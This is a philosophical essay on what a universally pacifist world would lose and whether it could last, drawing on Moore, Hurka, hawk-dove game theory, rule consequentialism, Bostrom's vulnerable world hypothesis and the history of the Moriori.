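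Smart thought people recoil from the deluded sadist out of habit, just as we would find cheese disgusting if someone had given us an electric shock whenever we tasted it as children. Sadists nearly always do harm, so we have learned to dislike sadism itself. In a universe where sadists' schemes always backfired and did good, we would like them better. Smart did not much want to argue the point, because people who disagree about it will still agree on what to do about actual sadists.

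Habit might also explain Moore's reaction to greater delight, since a torturer who enjoys his work more will probably do more of it. But explaining how people came to dislike something does not show that they are wrong to dislike it. Evolution presumably explains why people like pleasure, and hedonists do not take that as a reason to doubt that pleasure is good.

Most of us would prefer the deluded sadist to enjoy some other kind of dream. This preference ranks his pleasure below innocent pleasure, whereas Moore made the stronger claim that it is worse than nothing. The weaker judgement is enough to defend a pacifist world. People who lost their taste for cruelty could still enjoy food, jokes and chariot races, so even a hedonist would count as lost only the difference in value between the old pleasures and the new.

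The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi kept sadism out of the sum in another way. He measured people's good by their preferences but excluded antisocial ones, such as those arising from sadism, envy or malice. He argued that utilitarians take other people's preferences into account out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards a man does not require anyone to help him hurt somebody else. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, and his preferences still count unless they are hostile to others.

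Critics object that someone who defines the good in terms of preferences cannot call some of them bad without relying on a separate moral standard. It is also hard to say which preferences count as antisocial. For example, a boxing fan may hope for a knockout, and a widow may want her husband's murderer to suffer. Excluding a preference also gives it a value of zero, never a negative one. If the deluded sadist had no other preferences, his universe would be exactly as good as an empty one, a conclusion neither Smart nor Moore would accept.

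Other utilitarians say that cruelty may please the sadist but does not make him happy. They argue that a sadist who enjoys the torment of someone like himself insults qualities he shares with his victim, and so cannot respect himself as a human being. This may be true of some sadists, but others seem to respect themselves a great deal. Anyone who insists that these sadists are still unhappy seems to be redefining happiness.

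### Cruelty without victims

Few people are as deluded as Smart's sadist, but many enjoy violence against imaginary victims in films, games and daydreams. Someone with complete control over nature could let sharks hunt artificial fish that felt nothing, for ever. A hedonist would see no intrinsic harm in any of this, because it gives pleasure without causing pain.

Moore would not have to object to the sharks, which presumably enjoy eating the fish rather than causing them pain. Many players of violent games would likewise have as much fun shooting at targets. Moore's criticism applies to people who enjoy the agony itself. He thought this enjoyment was worse if they knew that what they enjoyed was evil, and also worse if they mistook it for something good.

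On Moore's view, relishing an invented murder is as bad in itself as relishing a real one if the two delights are the same. That is hard to believe, but it doesn't cover most people who laugh at a cartoon murder, because they would be sick at the sight of a real one. Someone who would be equally pleased by either is much more disturbing, even if he never sees a real murder.

A population that had cruel fantasies but never hurt anyone would not yet be fully pacifist. For Moore, removing the fantasies would be a further improvement. A hedonist would welcome the end of violence but might regret the loss of the fantasies, unless they led to real attacks or people found something equally enjoyable to think about.

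### Mixed goods

Compassion and courage seem more likely than sadism to be good in themselves, but both respond to something bad. Moore called them mixed goods, which are good as wholes even though an essential part of them is evil or ugly. He explained them using his principle of organic unities, which says that a whole can be worth more or less than the total value its parts would have separately.

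The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) puts the principle as a formula. If two things have the values *a* and *b* on their own, and their combination has the further value *c*, the whole is worth *a* + *b* + *c*. Moore applied this to punishment. If, to use invented numbers, a man's wickedness is worth −10, the pain of his punishment −4, and the justice of combining them +6, the total is −8. This is better than the −10 of unpunished wickedness, but it is still worse than zero, so nobody should want there to be criminals just so that they can be justly punished.

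Compassion combines an awareness of pain with a hatred of it. Courage likewise involves awareness of something bad, along with endurance or defiance. Moore argued that such feelings are valuable partly because they have the right object, since pitying someone for a happiness they deserved would not be admirable. He concluded that people with no conception of evil would lack some admirable states of mind.

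Moore did not take this as an argument for keeping some violence. Compassion requires the thought of suffering, and people can think of suffering that nobody undergoes. The audience at *King Lear* pities Lear although he is fictional. If the events of the play were real, the pity would be somewhat better because it would rest on a true belief, but Lear's suffering would outweigh that improvement. Moore saw no reason to think an ideal world would contain any actual evil, though he thought its inhabitants would need to imagine some.

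If Moore was right, pacifists could lose something of intrinsic value by no longer understanding stories about violence. Lem's treated characters, most of whom cannot even pretend to murder a dummy, would have trouble staging *Othello*. Pacifists who could still act in tragedies and be moved by them would avoid this loss.

People in a world of pacifists could also feel compassion for victims of past violence. Someone who wept over an account of the siege of Leningrad would feel compassion for people who really starved, so the belief behind it would be true, and nobody else would have to starve to make it possible. Pacifists could therefore keep even the small advantage that Moore saw in compassion for real suffering, at least for as long as they remembered that violence.

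Moore thought that where violence already exists, pitying the victims and hating the cruelty are good in themselves, even when they help no one. This gives people a reason to care about existing victims, but no reason to want more of them.

### How much compassion is worth

The principle of organic unities does not by itself show that compassion is worth less than the pain it responds to, since *c* could be any number. Hurka has tried to set a limit on that value. His account of virtue, which *Virtue, vice and value* (Hurka, 2001) develops in detail, builds on Moore and several of Moore's contemporaries. It starts with basic goods and evils, such as pleasure and pain, and adds four rules about people's attitudes to them.

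| Attitude | Towards something good | Towards something evil |
|---|---|---|
| Loving it | Good, as when someone is glad that a friend is well | Evil, as when a sadist enjoys a stranger's pain |
| Hating it | Evil, as when a rival envies someone's happiness | Good, as when a friend feels compassion |

The account is recursive, which means that its rules also apply to their own results. If Anna's pleasure is good, then Ben's delight in it is good, and so is Clara's delight in Ben's delight. If a torturer's enjoyment is evil, then so is a spectator's enjoyment of it.

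These rules determine whether an attitude is good or evil, but not how good or evil it is. For virtues, Hurka adds that an attitude's value is always smaller in magnitude than its object's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the captive's pain is worth −10 and a friend's compassion +4. The total of −6 is better than −10, so it is good that the friend cares. But it is worse than the zero that would have resulted if nobody had hurt the captive, so the compassion does not make up for the pain.

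Shame works in the same way. A man who is ashamed of his cruel impulses is better than one who is proud of them, but Hurka thinks it would be better still to have no such impulses. On Hurka's view, there is no more reason to regret that pacifists would never know the satisfaction of mastering their own cruelty than to regret that healthy people never recover from pneumonia.

Compassion is also painful for the person who feels it. Hiller (2012), in *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account*, credits Hurka with observing that people sometimes hide their troubles from friends to spare them the pain of sympathy. Hurka therefore regards the friend's distress as good because it is compassionate and bad because it is painful. If the distress itself is worth −2, the total in the example falls from −6 to −8.

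In *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (Hurka, 2010), Hurka also treats sadistic pleasure as both good and evil. It is good as pleasure and evil as malice, and the evil is usually greater. The exceptions are mild cases. Hurka thinks that someone who laughs heartily at a slightly unkind joke on late-night television may make the world a little better. A pacifist world might therefore lose something good if it lost the torturer's pleasure, even though that pleasure was bad overall.

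Hiller doubts that pleasure in evil has a good side to lose. Hurka had argued that nobody can consistently say that all pleasure is good except pleasure in evil. Suppose that Clara enjoys Ben's envy of Anna's happiness. Whether Clara's pleasure is good depends on whether Ben's envy is evil, which depends on whether Anna's happiness is good. But the rule was supposed to settle when pleasure is good, so Hurka thought the reasoning was circular.

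Hiller answers by starting with Anna's pleasure. If she is simply enjoying some chocolate, her pleasure is not about anyone else's pleasure or pain, so it can be good under a basic rule. Ben's envy is then evil because it is pain at something good, and Clara's pleasure is evil because it is delight in something evil. This reasoning is not circular. It seems to work, and it lets Hurka's critics say that sadistic pleasure has no good in it at all.

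### Crowds of compassionate people

Under Hurka's limit, each person's compassion is worth less than the pain it responds to, but the compassion of many people can together outweigh that pain. If the captive's pain is worth −10 and each compassionate onlooker adds +4, two onlookers bring the total to −2 and three bring it to +2. Broadcasting the torture to a million compassionate viewers would then make it seem very good overall.

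Admiration causes a similar problem, because the recursive rules make it good to admire the friend's compassion, good to admire that admiration, and so on. If each attitude is worth half as much as its object, a long chain adds 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on to the −10 for the captive's pain, and the total approaches zero but never reaches it. If each attitude is worth six-tenths as much, the chain adds 6, 3.6, 2.16 and so on, for a total of nearly 15. The pain then seems worthwhile, although every attitude has less value than its object.

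One possible fix is to give each additional viewer's compassion less value. If the first adds 4, the second 2, the third 1 and so on, no audience can add as much as 8, and the total stays below −2. But the millionth viewer may care as much as the first, and it is not obvious why her compassion should be worth almost nothing. Another possible fix is to count the viewers' own distress. If each viewer suffers more than their compassion is worth, a larger audience makes things worse, but this will be true of only some audiences.

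Moore would have denied that any audience could make the torture good on the whole, because he thought real evil always outweighed the response to it. His principle of organic unities allows him to say this, since the combination of a victim and a million viewers may have a value of its own, but it would equally have allowed him to say the opposite. Smart similarly complained that Moore could use the principle to reach any practical verdict that the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross reached by appealing to duties.

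None of these replies is fully satisfying, but it would plainly be monstrous to torture someone to give viewers a person to pity. If simply adding up the good and the bad implies that we should do it, we have more reason to doubt that method than to accept the torture. Even someone who trusted the method would not need violence. People can care about only so many strangers at once, and a pacifist world would still have cancer patients and shipwreck victims for those viewers to pity.

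### Harm as bad in itself

Moore and Hurka say most about people who love evil or hate good, but much violence involves neither. The robber who only wanted to open a safe, for example, is callous, and Hurka does count caring far too much about oneself compared with others as a vice. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2022) goes further, arguing that harming others is bad in itself, in addition to the harm the victim suffers. He allows exceptions, such as self-defence and harm that prevents a greater evil, which would probably cover the passer-by who punches the strangler.

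Knutsson begins with the most monstrous people in history, whose lives seem bad partly because of what they did. He then considers ordinary violent criminals, people who do milder or more indirect harm, and finally animals that kill without understanding what they are doing. At each step he looks for a relevant difference that could stop the harm from making the life worse, and he finds none. He adds that harmful acts often express brutality or a lack of concern.

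On the version Knutsson usually has in mind, harming people makes the harmer's own life worse. On this view, a torturer who dies contented has had a worse life than he thinks, and he would benefit from the change to pacifism as his victims would. This is plausible for the torturer but much harder to accept for a fox that has killed many hens and seems to have had a good life as a fox.

If cruelty is bad in itself, kindness may be good in itself and might offset cruelty. Knutsson replies that people can fall short of ideal behaviour but earn no credit for reaching it. He also thinks that no amount of kindness could counterbalance the worst acts. Someone who condemns cruelty by intuition may find it just as intuitive that kindness deserves credit, so the first reply will persuade only those who already see goodness as the absence of faults. The second is easier to accept, since few people would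 say that a neighbour's kindness makes up for a death camp.

Pacifism would not remove everything on Knutsson's list of bad acts and traits. People who never hit anyone can still pollute, risk other people's lives and remain cheerful while others are miserable. In Knutsson's wider philosophy, reducing gruesome violence is worthwhile for its own sake, but nothing has positive value and an empty world is the best possible one. He can therefore agree that a pacifist world would not be the best possible, but an admirer of courage would be unlikely to welcome his reason, which is that the world would not be empty.

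### The size of the loss

Theories that rank virtue very highly might imply the largest loss from universal pacifism. Moore thought that appropriate attitudes were often worth less than their objects, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Ross, like the earlier Oxford philosopher Hastings Rashdall, considered virtue the greatest intrinsic good. *Virtue is a Great Moral Good*, a reply to Hurka, defends the Aristotelian view that the value of virtue differs from that of good states of affairs and is in some sense greater. If courage matters that much, people with fewer occasions for it might be missing a great deal.

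Yet Ross and Rashdall also considered vice the greatest evil, and violence produces vice more reliably than virtue. The torturer in the flat is cruel whether or not anyone responds bravely. It is also hard to believe that virtue outranks all other goods and evils. Hurka points out that if it did, a virtuous person in endless agony would have an overwhelmingly good life. An Aristotelian can avoid this by refusing to treat virtue as a quantity to increase, but then has no reason to arrange attacks so that people can resist them bravely.

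| Theory | What a pacifist world would lose | How large the loss would be |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | The pleasure people took in cruelty, real or imagined | Small if they find other pleasures |
| Harsanyi's utilitarianism | Nothing | None |
| Perfectionism | Excellence in fighting | One field of achievement among many |
| Moore's theory | Compassion and courage in response to new violence | Almost none if people keep their tragedies and histories |
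| Hurka's account | The same virtues, and any good in sadistic pleasure | Less than the evil removed, except perhaps where crowds are involved |
| Ross's ranking of virtue | The same virtues | Possibly large, but set against an end to much of the worst vice |
| Knutsson's view | Nothing | None |

These losses would outweigh the gain only if we added up the pleasure of huge crowds enjoying cruelty, or the compassion of huge crowds pitying its victims, and assumed that the crowds could find nothing else to enjoy or pity. The losses matter more when we compare a world of pacifists with the best world. But pacifists could make up for most of them with good tragedies, honest histories and dangerous work, none of which needs a new victim.

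## Models of a population that will not fight

Good tragedies and dangerous work would do little good in a pacifist world that soon collapsed. Peace can be the best arrangement for everyone and still be unstable, because the first person to break it may gain by doing so. Biologists found a simple way to show this while trying to explain why animals fight so gently.

### Hawks and doves

In many species, males compete without using their most dangerous weapons. Some snakes wrestle but do not bite, and a mule deer stops attacking when its rival turns away and exposes its side. Biologists used to explain this restraint by its benefit to the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked whether restraint also benefits the individual. They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, roughly a way of behaving that no rare alternative can beat once most of a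 population has adopted it.

Their computer simulation had five strategies. A simpler game that grew out of their work has only two, which makes the difficulty for pacifists easier to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* describes a version in which two animals want the same prize. Hawks fight for it, while doves retreat as soon as the other animal attacks. Two doves share the prize, and a hawk that meets a dove takes all of it. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the prize or get hurt.

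Suppose the prize is worth 2 points and an injury takes away 4. When two doves meet, they get 1 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. When two hawks meet, each wins 2 half the time and loses 4 half the time, for an average of (2 − 4) / 2 = −1.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets | −1 | 2 |
| A dove gets | 0 | 1 |

In a population of doves, each animal has an average payoff of 1, and no mixture of hawks and doves has a higher average. But the first hawk to appear meets only doves, so it averages 2. If successful animals have more offspring, there will soon be more hawks.

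As hawks spread, they start to meet each other. If *p* is the proportion of hawks, a hawk averages 2(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 2 − 3*p*, and a dove averages 1 − *p*. When hawks make up 10 per cent of the population, they average 1.7 and doves 0.9. When hawks make up 90 per cent, they average −0.7 and doves 0.1, so the number of hawks falls. The two averages are equal when 2 − 3*p* = 1 − *p*, which happens when half the population are hawks and everyone averages 0.5.

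Even the hawks are now worse off than the doves were at the start. A single hawk would gain nothing by becoming a dove, because doves also average 0.5. The animals could return to the better arrangement only by changing together, and the next hawk to appear would undo the change.

The first hawks barely lower the population's average payoff, because a hawk that robs a dove only transfers the prize. Value is lost only when two hawks fight. The average payoff is 1 − 2*p*², where *p* is the proportion of hawks, so it falls by just 0.0002 if 1 per cent are hawks. The losses become large only once hawks are common. In a human population, the victims' fear and grief would also count, and they would begin with the first robbery.

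Deadlier fights make a population more peaceful, but never completely so. As long as the loss from an injury is greater than the value of the prize, the stable proportion of hawks is the value of the prize divided by that loss. If the loss were 40 instead of 4, hawks would settle at 5 per cent of the population and the average payoff would be 0.95. If the loss were only 1, a hawk would do better than a dove against any opponent, and the whole population would become hawks.

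### Fighting back

A retaliator behaves like a dove until another animal attacks, and then it fights. A population of retaliators therefore looks like a population of doves, and everyone in it gets an average payoff of 1. But a hawk among retaliators has to fight every time and averages −1, so it cannot spread.

Doves can safely replace some retaliators, and they share the benefits of a peace that others are ready to defend. If *d* is the proportion of doves and the rest are retaliators, a hawk averages 2*d* − (1 − *d*), or 3*d* − 1. This exceeds the 1 that everyone else gets only when more than two thirds of the population are doves. A large pacifist majority can therefore be safe if nearly everyone else will fight back.

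Unfortunately, nothing keeps the proportion of doves below two thirds. While there are no hawks, doves and retaliators do equally well, so the proportion of doves can drift upwards by chance. When hawks arrive, a retaliator loses 1 on average in each meeting with one, while a dove only forgoes the prize. Retaliators therefore bear the losses of keeping the peace, although doves benefit from it too.

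Maynard Smith and Price's simulation gave a more favourable picture of retaliation, which did better than not fighting when the opponent would give way. They ran 2,000 contests between each pair of strategies, with 60 points for a win and a loss of 100 for a serious injury. Against Bully, which attacks first but gives way if its opponent keeps fighting, Retaliator averaged 57.1 and a non-fighter called Mouse averaged 19.5. Against Hawk, which does not give way, Mouse again averaged 19.5, but Retaliator averaged −22.3.

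A population of Mice was easy to exploit. Mice averaged 29 points against each other, while a Hawk or a Bully averaged 80 against them. A population of Retaliators was stable, although a Mouse did equally well in it. If more than 7 per cent of the population were Mice, the most common type would become Prober-Retaliator, which fights back but also sometimes attacks to see whether its opponent will fight back. Maynard Smith and Price pointed out that young, old, sick and injured animals behave like Mice whatever their genes. A population that relies on retaliation may therefore always contain some animals that test the weak.

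They concluded that a stable strategy requires animals to meet dangerous attacks with dangerous attacks. But they also wrote that threats need the backing of "physical aggression or other sanctions", and pacifists have many sanctions that injure nobody. They can refuse to trade with a robber, employ him or let him into their homes. In the two-strategy game, a sanction that lowered the robber's payoff by more than 1 would leave him with less than a dove gets from sharing. If people identified only half the robbers, it would have to lower the payoff of those they caught by more than 2. Such refusals might deter a robber who needs other people's cooperation, but not one who can take whatever he needs.

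### What the model leaves out

In the game, hawks first appear by mutation. If the inhabitants of a pacifist world could never become violent, no hawk would appear, so how well one would do would not matter. The model shows that peace is vulnerable to anyone willing to exploit it, but it cannot show whether such a person will appear.

Whether a peaceful population would stay peaceful depends on how its members became so. Pacifists by conviction can work out that a robber would do well among them, and a hungry one might start robbing. People who have lost the desire to attack will not be tempted, but their children would need to inherit the change, learn it or receive a treatment like betrization in Stanisław Lem's novel *Return from the Stars*.

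The animals in the game also have no police, courts or memory of earlier contests. *Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (Johnstone, 2001) added bystanders who watch other animals fight and change how they treat the contestants. People do this all the time, and they also gossip. Everyone may refuse to deal with a known robber, but people can also fight to gain a reputation for toughness.

Doves in the game can always retreat unharmed. Maynard Smith and Price found that if retreating were as harmful as a serious injury, Hawk would become the best strategy. A family whose field is stolen is in the dove's position only if it can survive without the field.

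Finally, the numbers in the game measure reproductive success. A warlord with forty children does well by this standard even if everyone around him is miserable. The game can help predict whether a pacifist world would last, but not how good it would be.

### A rule for everyone

Moral philosophers face a similar problem. Act consequentialists judge each act by its own consequences. Rule consequentialists say an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. Perl, in *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism* (2023), illustrates the appeal of this view with a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A sheriff can stop a mob from hanging five people by framing one innocent person. If nobody would find out, an act consequentialist may have to approve of the framing. A rule consequentialist can reply that people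 are much better off with courts they can trust, which they can have only if officials in general refuse to frame the innocent.

But suppose the best rules are those that would do the most good if everyone accepted them. If everyone accepted a rule against ever using violence, there would be no violence, so this seems to be one of the best rules. A passer-by who sees a man strangling a stranger would then be forbidden to use force to stop him, because the rule would prevent such attacks if everyone accepted it.

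The British philosopher Derek Parfit used pacifism in *On What Matters* (2011) to illustrate what he called the ideal world objection, which is that a rule that would be excellent if everyone followed it may be disastrous when some people do not. Perl adds that even pacifists should dislike defending their view by imagining that everyone shares it, because this defense treats actual violence as irrelevant. Gandhi and King did not recommend nonviolence on the grounds that nobody would attack their followers.

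An obvious repair is a conditional rule that forbids violence unless someone else is violent first, and then permits defence. This is the retaliator's strategy, and it has the same weakness. If everyone follows the rule, nobody is ever violent first, so the consequences are exactly the same as if everyone were an unconditional pacifist. Because the two rules tie, the passer-by may still follow the one that requires him to do nothing. Parfit noticed that a much worse rule also ties with them. It forbids violence unless someone else is violent first, and then requires people to kill as many others as they can, but the requirement to kill never applies if everyone complies.

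The philosopher Abelard Podgorski, in *Wouldn't it be Nice?* (2018), considers three ways of breaking the tie. Rule consequentialists could require only what all the best rules require, but these rules differ about the strangler. They could choose whichever rule would work best in the actual situation, but because someone is always breaking the rules, they would then always be act consequentialists. Or they could choose the rule closest to conventional morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) defends this last method by arguing that social changes often have unexpected bad effects. The method gives a sensible answer where custom already allows people to defend each other, but Podgorski objects that it would require a massacre if custom favoured it.

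It takes time and effort to teach children when they may defend themselves and how much force they may use. In a world where nobody attacks anyone, this effort would be wasted. Unconditional pacifism, which is simpler to teach, could therefore be better than a rule that permits self-defence, even if the two were otherwise equally good.

### Rules for a partly violent world

Most rule consequentialists now try to choose rules that would also work when some people reject them. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines that about 90 per cent of each new generation accept the rules, which leaves enough dissenters to justify rules about defence and punishment. Michael Ridge thinks any single figure is arbitrary, and averages a rule's consequences over every level of acceptance from 0 to 100 per cent. Parfit preferred rules that do best at every level. Others ask which rules it would be best to teach,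 knowing that the teaching will not always succeed. A few, including Teemu Toppinen, still choose rules by supposing that everyone accepts them, a view that *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions* classes as "top rate".

In the hawk–dove game, the value of pacifism depends on what the dissenters do. If 10 per cent of the population are hawks and the rest are doves, the whole population averages 0.98. If the rest are retaliators, it averages only 0.62, because every meeting with a hawk is now a fight. A comparison that holds the proportion of hawks at 10 per cent therefore favours pacifism. But hawks among doves average 1.7 and will multiply until everyone averages 0.5, while hawks among retaliators average −1 and will die out, after which everyone averages 1. The case for fighting back depends on this effect on the number of hawks, which the fixed comparison ignores. The Stanford Encyclopedia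 of Philosophy reports a related point from Holly Smith, that the consequences of a rule accepted by 90 per cent of people depend on what the other 10 per cent accept and are inclined to do.

Podgorski thinks that the newer theories probably don't require pacifism, since even a few violent people would spoil its benefits. But he argues that they have the same underlying fault. He imagines "utility landmines", devices that release enormous benefits or harms under very specific conditions. One will make life wonderful for ever if everybody does a jumping jack at noon. Another will destroy the universe if some people do one and others don't. Most people don't intend to do one. A theory that considers only what would happen if everyone followed a rule will permit, or even require, the jumping jack that destroys the universe.

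Hooker's version fails in the same way if the first device responds to 90 per cent of people rather than all of them. For Ridge's version, suppose that a pacifist rule would be worth 1,000 whenever more than 80 per cent of people accepted it and −100 otherwise, while a rule allowing self-defence would be worth 50 at every level of acceptance. Pacifism would average 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × (−100) = 120, which is more than 50, so Ridge's version would favour it even in a country where only 30 per cent of people accepted it and it was leading to disaster. In Parfit's version, the devices could make different rules best at different levels, so that no rule would be best at all of them.

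A rule consequentialist could avoid these results by making each rule's consequences in the actual situation decisive. But then any rule that led to a bad act here and now would be worse than an otherwise identical rule with an exception for this case. After enough exceptions, the theory would recommend the same acts as act consequentialism. Podgorski concludes that philosophers went wrong because they judged what one person should do by looking at worlds that person could not bring about, not because the worlds they imagined were too good.

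Utility landmines may seem too far-fetched to refute anything, and Perl argues that some objections of this kind do beg the question. He distinguishes two sorts, using gremlin examples that build on the philosopher Gideon Rosen's work. An inactive gremlin would cause havoc if everyone accepted decent moral rules, but that will never happen, so the gremlin never does anything. An active gremlin creates a new disaster for each person who rejects the morality of Roman slave-owners. Most people feel sure that neither gremlin could make it permissible to beat a slave.

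Perl thinks that rule consequentialists can dismiss this feeling in the case of the active gremlin. On their theory, what is right depends on complicated facts about how rules affect whole societies. Ordinary people cannot work these out as a development economist might, so their moral judgements must be reliable for some other reason, perhaps because their communities have learned from long experience which rules work. No community has experience of gremlins, so a strong conviction about them may be like the impression that a pencil in a glass of water is bent, which persists even in people who know better.

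This reply has a consequence that is hard to believe, though Perl accepts it. If rule consequentialism is true, an all-knowing God would believe that an active gremlin changes people's obligations. The reply also doesn't help anyone who wants to derive a duty of pacifism from the benefits of universal peace. Those benefits, like the inactive gremlin, belong to a world that does not exist, and Perl considers it legitimate to object on that ground.

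In *Solving the ideal worlds problem* (2021), Perl had already proposed a theory that doesn't rely on imaginary worlds. It credits a rule with the good that actually results from the acts the rule classes as right. Unconditional pacifism would get no credit for a universal peace that never happened, while a rule permitting defence would get credit for the stranger whom the passer-by saved. Critics reply that a rule's past successes can still outweigh the harm it is about to do. If disarmament had brought peace to a hundred villages, a rule of disarming might still be rated highly when a gang attacked the next one.

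The debate is still open. Rumbold (2024) surveys the replies in *The ideal worlds objection* and finds that they have problems of their own. He describes the objection as potentially fatal to several influential theories, including rule consequentialism, Kant's test of whether a person's principle could become a law of nature, and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

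None of this makes a pacifist world less attractive, because the ideal world objection concerns what one person should do while others remain violent, whereas in the thought experiment everyone changes at once. Podgorski himself thinks it wrong to pass up an enormous benefit that one can bring about without a comparable moral downside. An ordinary citizen cannot bring about universal pacifism, but for someone who could, its benefits would count in full.

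### Eight thousand exceptions

A change that reached nearly everyone would be a different matter, especially if one person could do enormous damage. Persson and Savulescu use "ultimate harm" to mean making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They start by observing that it is easier to harm people than to help them. Almost any driver could kill several pedestrians, but few will ever have the chance to save as many lives. Science widens this gap by giving small groups, and eventually individuals, the power to kill millions. Once enough people have that power, even a tiny proportion of malicious people among them is too high. Persson and Savulescu conclude that people urgently need better motives as well as more knowledge.

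Universal pacifism would leave no malicious actors. But if the change failed for one person in a million, 8,000 people in a world of eight billion would still be violent. They would barely affect the average payoff in the hawk–dove game, which depends on the proportion of hawks, whereas the danger from a weapon that can destroy a civilisation depends on the number of people who might use it.

Suppose that anyone could build such a weapon, and that each person who remains violent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of building and using one. The chance of at least one attack would then be as follows.

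| People who remain violent | Number | Chance of an attack within a year | Within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | 55% | Almost 100% |
| One in ten million | 800 | 8% | More than 99.9% |
| One in a billion | 8 | 0.08% | 8% |

These figures are invented, and the chance for each person may be far too high, since few violent people want to destroy a civilisation. The robber who breaks a man's fingers to open a safe wants to live and spend the money. But the table shows why even a great improvement in people's motives might not be enough. Reducing the number of violent people from 8,000 to 800 would only delay an attack.

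The danger also depends on which 8,000 people the change misses. Suppose that 80,000 people alive today would use such a weapon. If the change missed one person in a million at random, there would be only about an 8 per cent chance that it missed any of them. But it might fail on the people with the strongest taste for killing, in which case all 8,000 could be dangerous. A voluntary treatment would have the same defect, because the people who most needed it would be the least likely to want it. For this reason, Persson and Savulescu have argued that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory.

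Retaliation would not solve the problem. In the hawk–dove game, deadlier fights reduce the number of hawks because the hawks themselves get hurt. The risk of injury does not deter someone who is willing to die or can attack anonymously. Retaliation also requires a victim who can still hit back. Maynard Smith and Price considered raising the chance of serious injury from a single dangerous move from 10 to 90 per cent, and found that striking first would then be advantageous and Hawk would become stable. A population of retaliators has little advantage over a population of doves against weapons that can disable a victim in one strike.

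In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The inventions drawn so far have been mostly beneficial, with some mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists did not know in advance that making one would be much harder.

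Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Such devastation could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom says it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not say that it is true. Defences may improve along with weapons, and there may be no invention as destructive and as easy to make as his imaginary bomb.

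Bostrom thinks the present world is vulnerable because it has limited means of policing individuals, limited means of settling global problems, and people with a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. People in a pacifist world would have different motives, so it would be safe from murderers with home-made bombs and from governments tempted to launch a surprise attack. But pacifists could still draw the black balls Bostrom describes that require no violence, such as an experiment that goes disastrously wrong or a product that benefits each user while slowly ruining the climate.

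If the change left even a few violent people, a pacifist world might still need Bostrom's other remedies. He considers worldwide surveillance, with everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones and officials intervening when someone seems to be building a weapon. This surveillance would be less frightening if the officials had no taste for cruelty, though they could still be petty or corrupt. But officials unwilling to injure anyone might fail to stop an armed man. If one of the 8,000 took control of the system, nobody could remove him by force.

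### Insiders and outsiders

Pacifism protects a population from its own members but not from outsiders. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, who had renounced war among themselves, lost their islands to invaders in 1835.

If one country became pacifist while its neighbours did not, it might become safer from murder but less safe from invasion. Suppose the country has 500 murders a year, and an invasion would kill 100,000 people. Pacifism would end the murders, but if it raised the yearly chance of invasion from 0.1 to 1 per cent, it would cause an average of 900 additional deaths a year, more than the murders it prevented. If it raised the chance only to 0.5 per cent, it would cause an average of 400, and fewer people would die overall. Since the murders would stop at once and the invasion might not come for a century, the country could be making a terrible mistake for several generations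 without noticing.

Readiness to fight outsiders also has drawbacks. Suppose that one in ten of a population's meetings is with a raider who behaves like a hawk. Doves lose the prize to every raider and average a payoff of 0.9. Retaliators who never deter anyone average 0.8, because they also get hurt. If deterred raiders behave peacefully, fighting back becomes worthwhile once it deters more than half the raids. An army can also turn on the people it was meant to protect, so keeping one makes a country less safe from insiders.

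In the game, doves can only share or retreat, but real pacifists could lock their doors, hide their food or refuse to work for an invader. Refusal would be a serious problem for a conqueror who wanted taxes and labour, but no problem for one who wanted the land without the people.

A worldwide change would leave no foreign armies, and the only outsiders would be the people it had missed. If 8,000 of them were scattered across the world, they might never meet. Many would live among people who noticed what they were like and could restrain them without hurting them, as a nurse restrains a delirious patient. But if the change had missed a single remote region, all 8,000 might live there together, with their own weapons and leaders. They would be outnumbered a million to one, but everyone else would be unarmed and unwilling to fight them.

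## Peaceful societies, experiments and surveys

Something close to this happened in 1835 on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. The Moriori had lived there for centuries under a law that they traced to a chief called Nunuku, who had forbidden killing after a period of bloodshed. Two angry men could still hit each other with sticks no thicker than a thumb, but they had to stop as soon as one of them bled.

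Late that year, about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived by ship with guns. Wars between tribes had driven them from their homes in New Zealand. There were about 1,700 Moriori, and at first they fed the newcomers and nursed those who had fallen ill on the voyage. When the newcomers began to claim the land, the Moriori held a council. Some of the younger men wanted to fight, but the elders prevailed, insisting that Nunuku's law still applied. The invaders killed roughly 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. Disease, overwork and despair killed most of the survivors, and by 1862 only about 100 remained.

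Pacifism surely made the conquest easier, but fighting might not have saved the Moriori. They had no guns or experience of war, while the invaders had both and had still lost their own homes to stronger tribes. But the Moriori lacked weapons partly because they had been at peace for so long, so a defender of pacifism can't attribute this to bad luck.

Moriori life before the invasion does not sound dull. People carved human figures into the bark of living trees, and men crossed rough seas on rafts to catch young albatrosses on offshore rocks. Stick fights gave them an outlet for anger and rivalry. But outsiders recorded little about the islands before 1835, so nobody can say whether the Moriori would have been more artistic or more ambitious if they had kept killing each other. Their only protection was the ocean, which was enough until ships could cross it easily.

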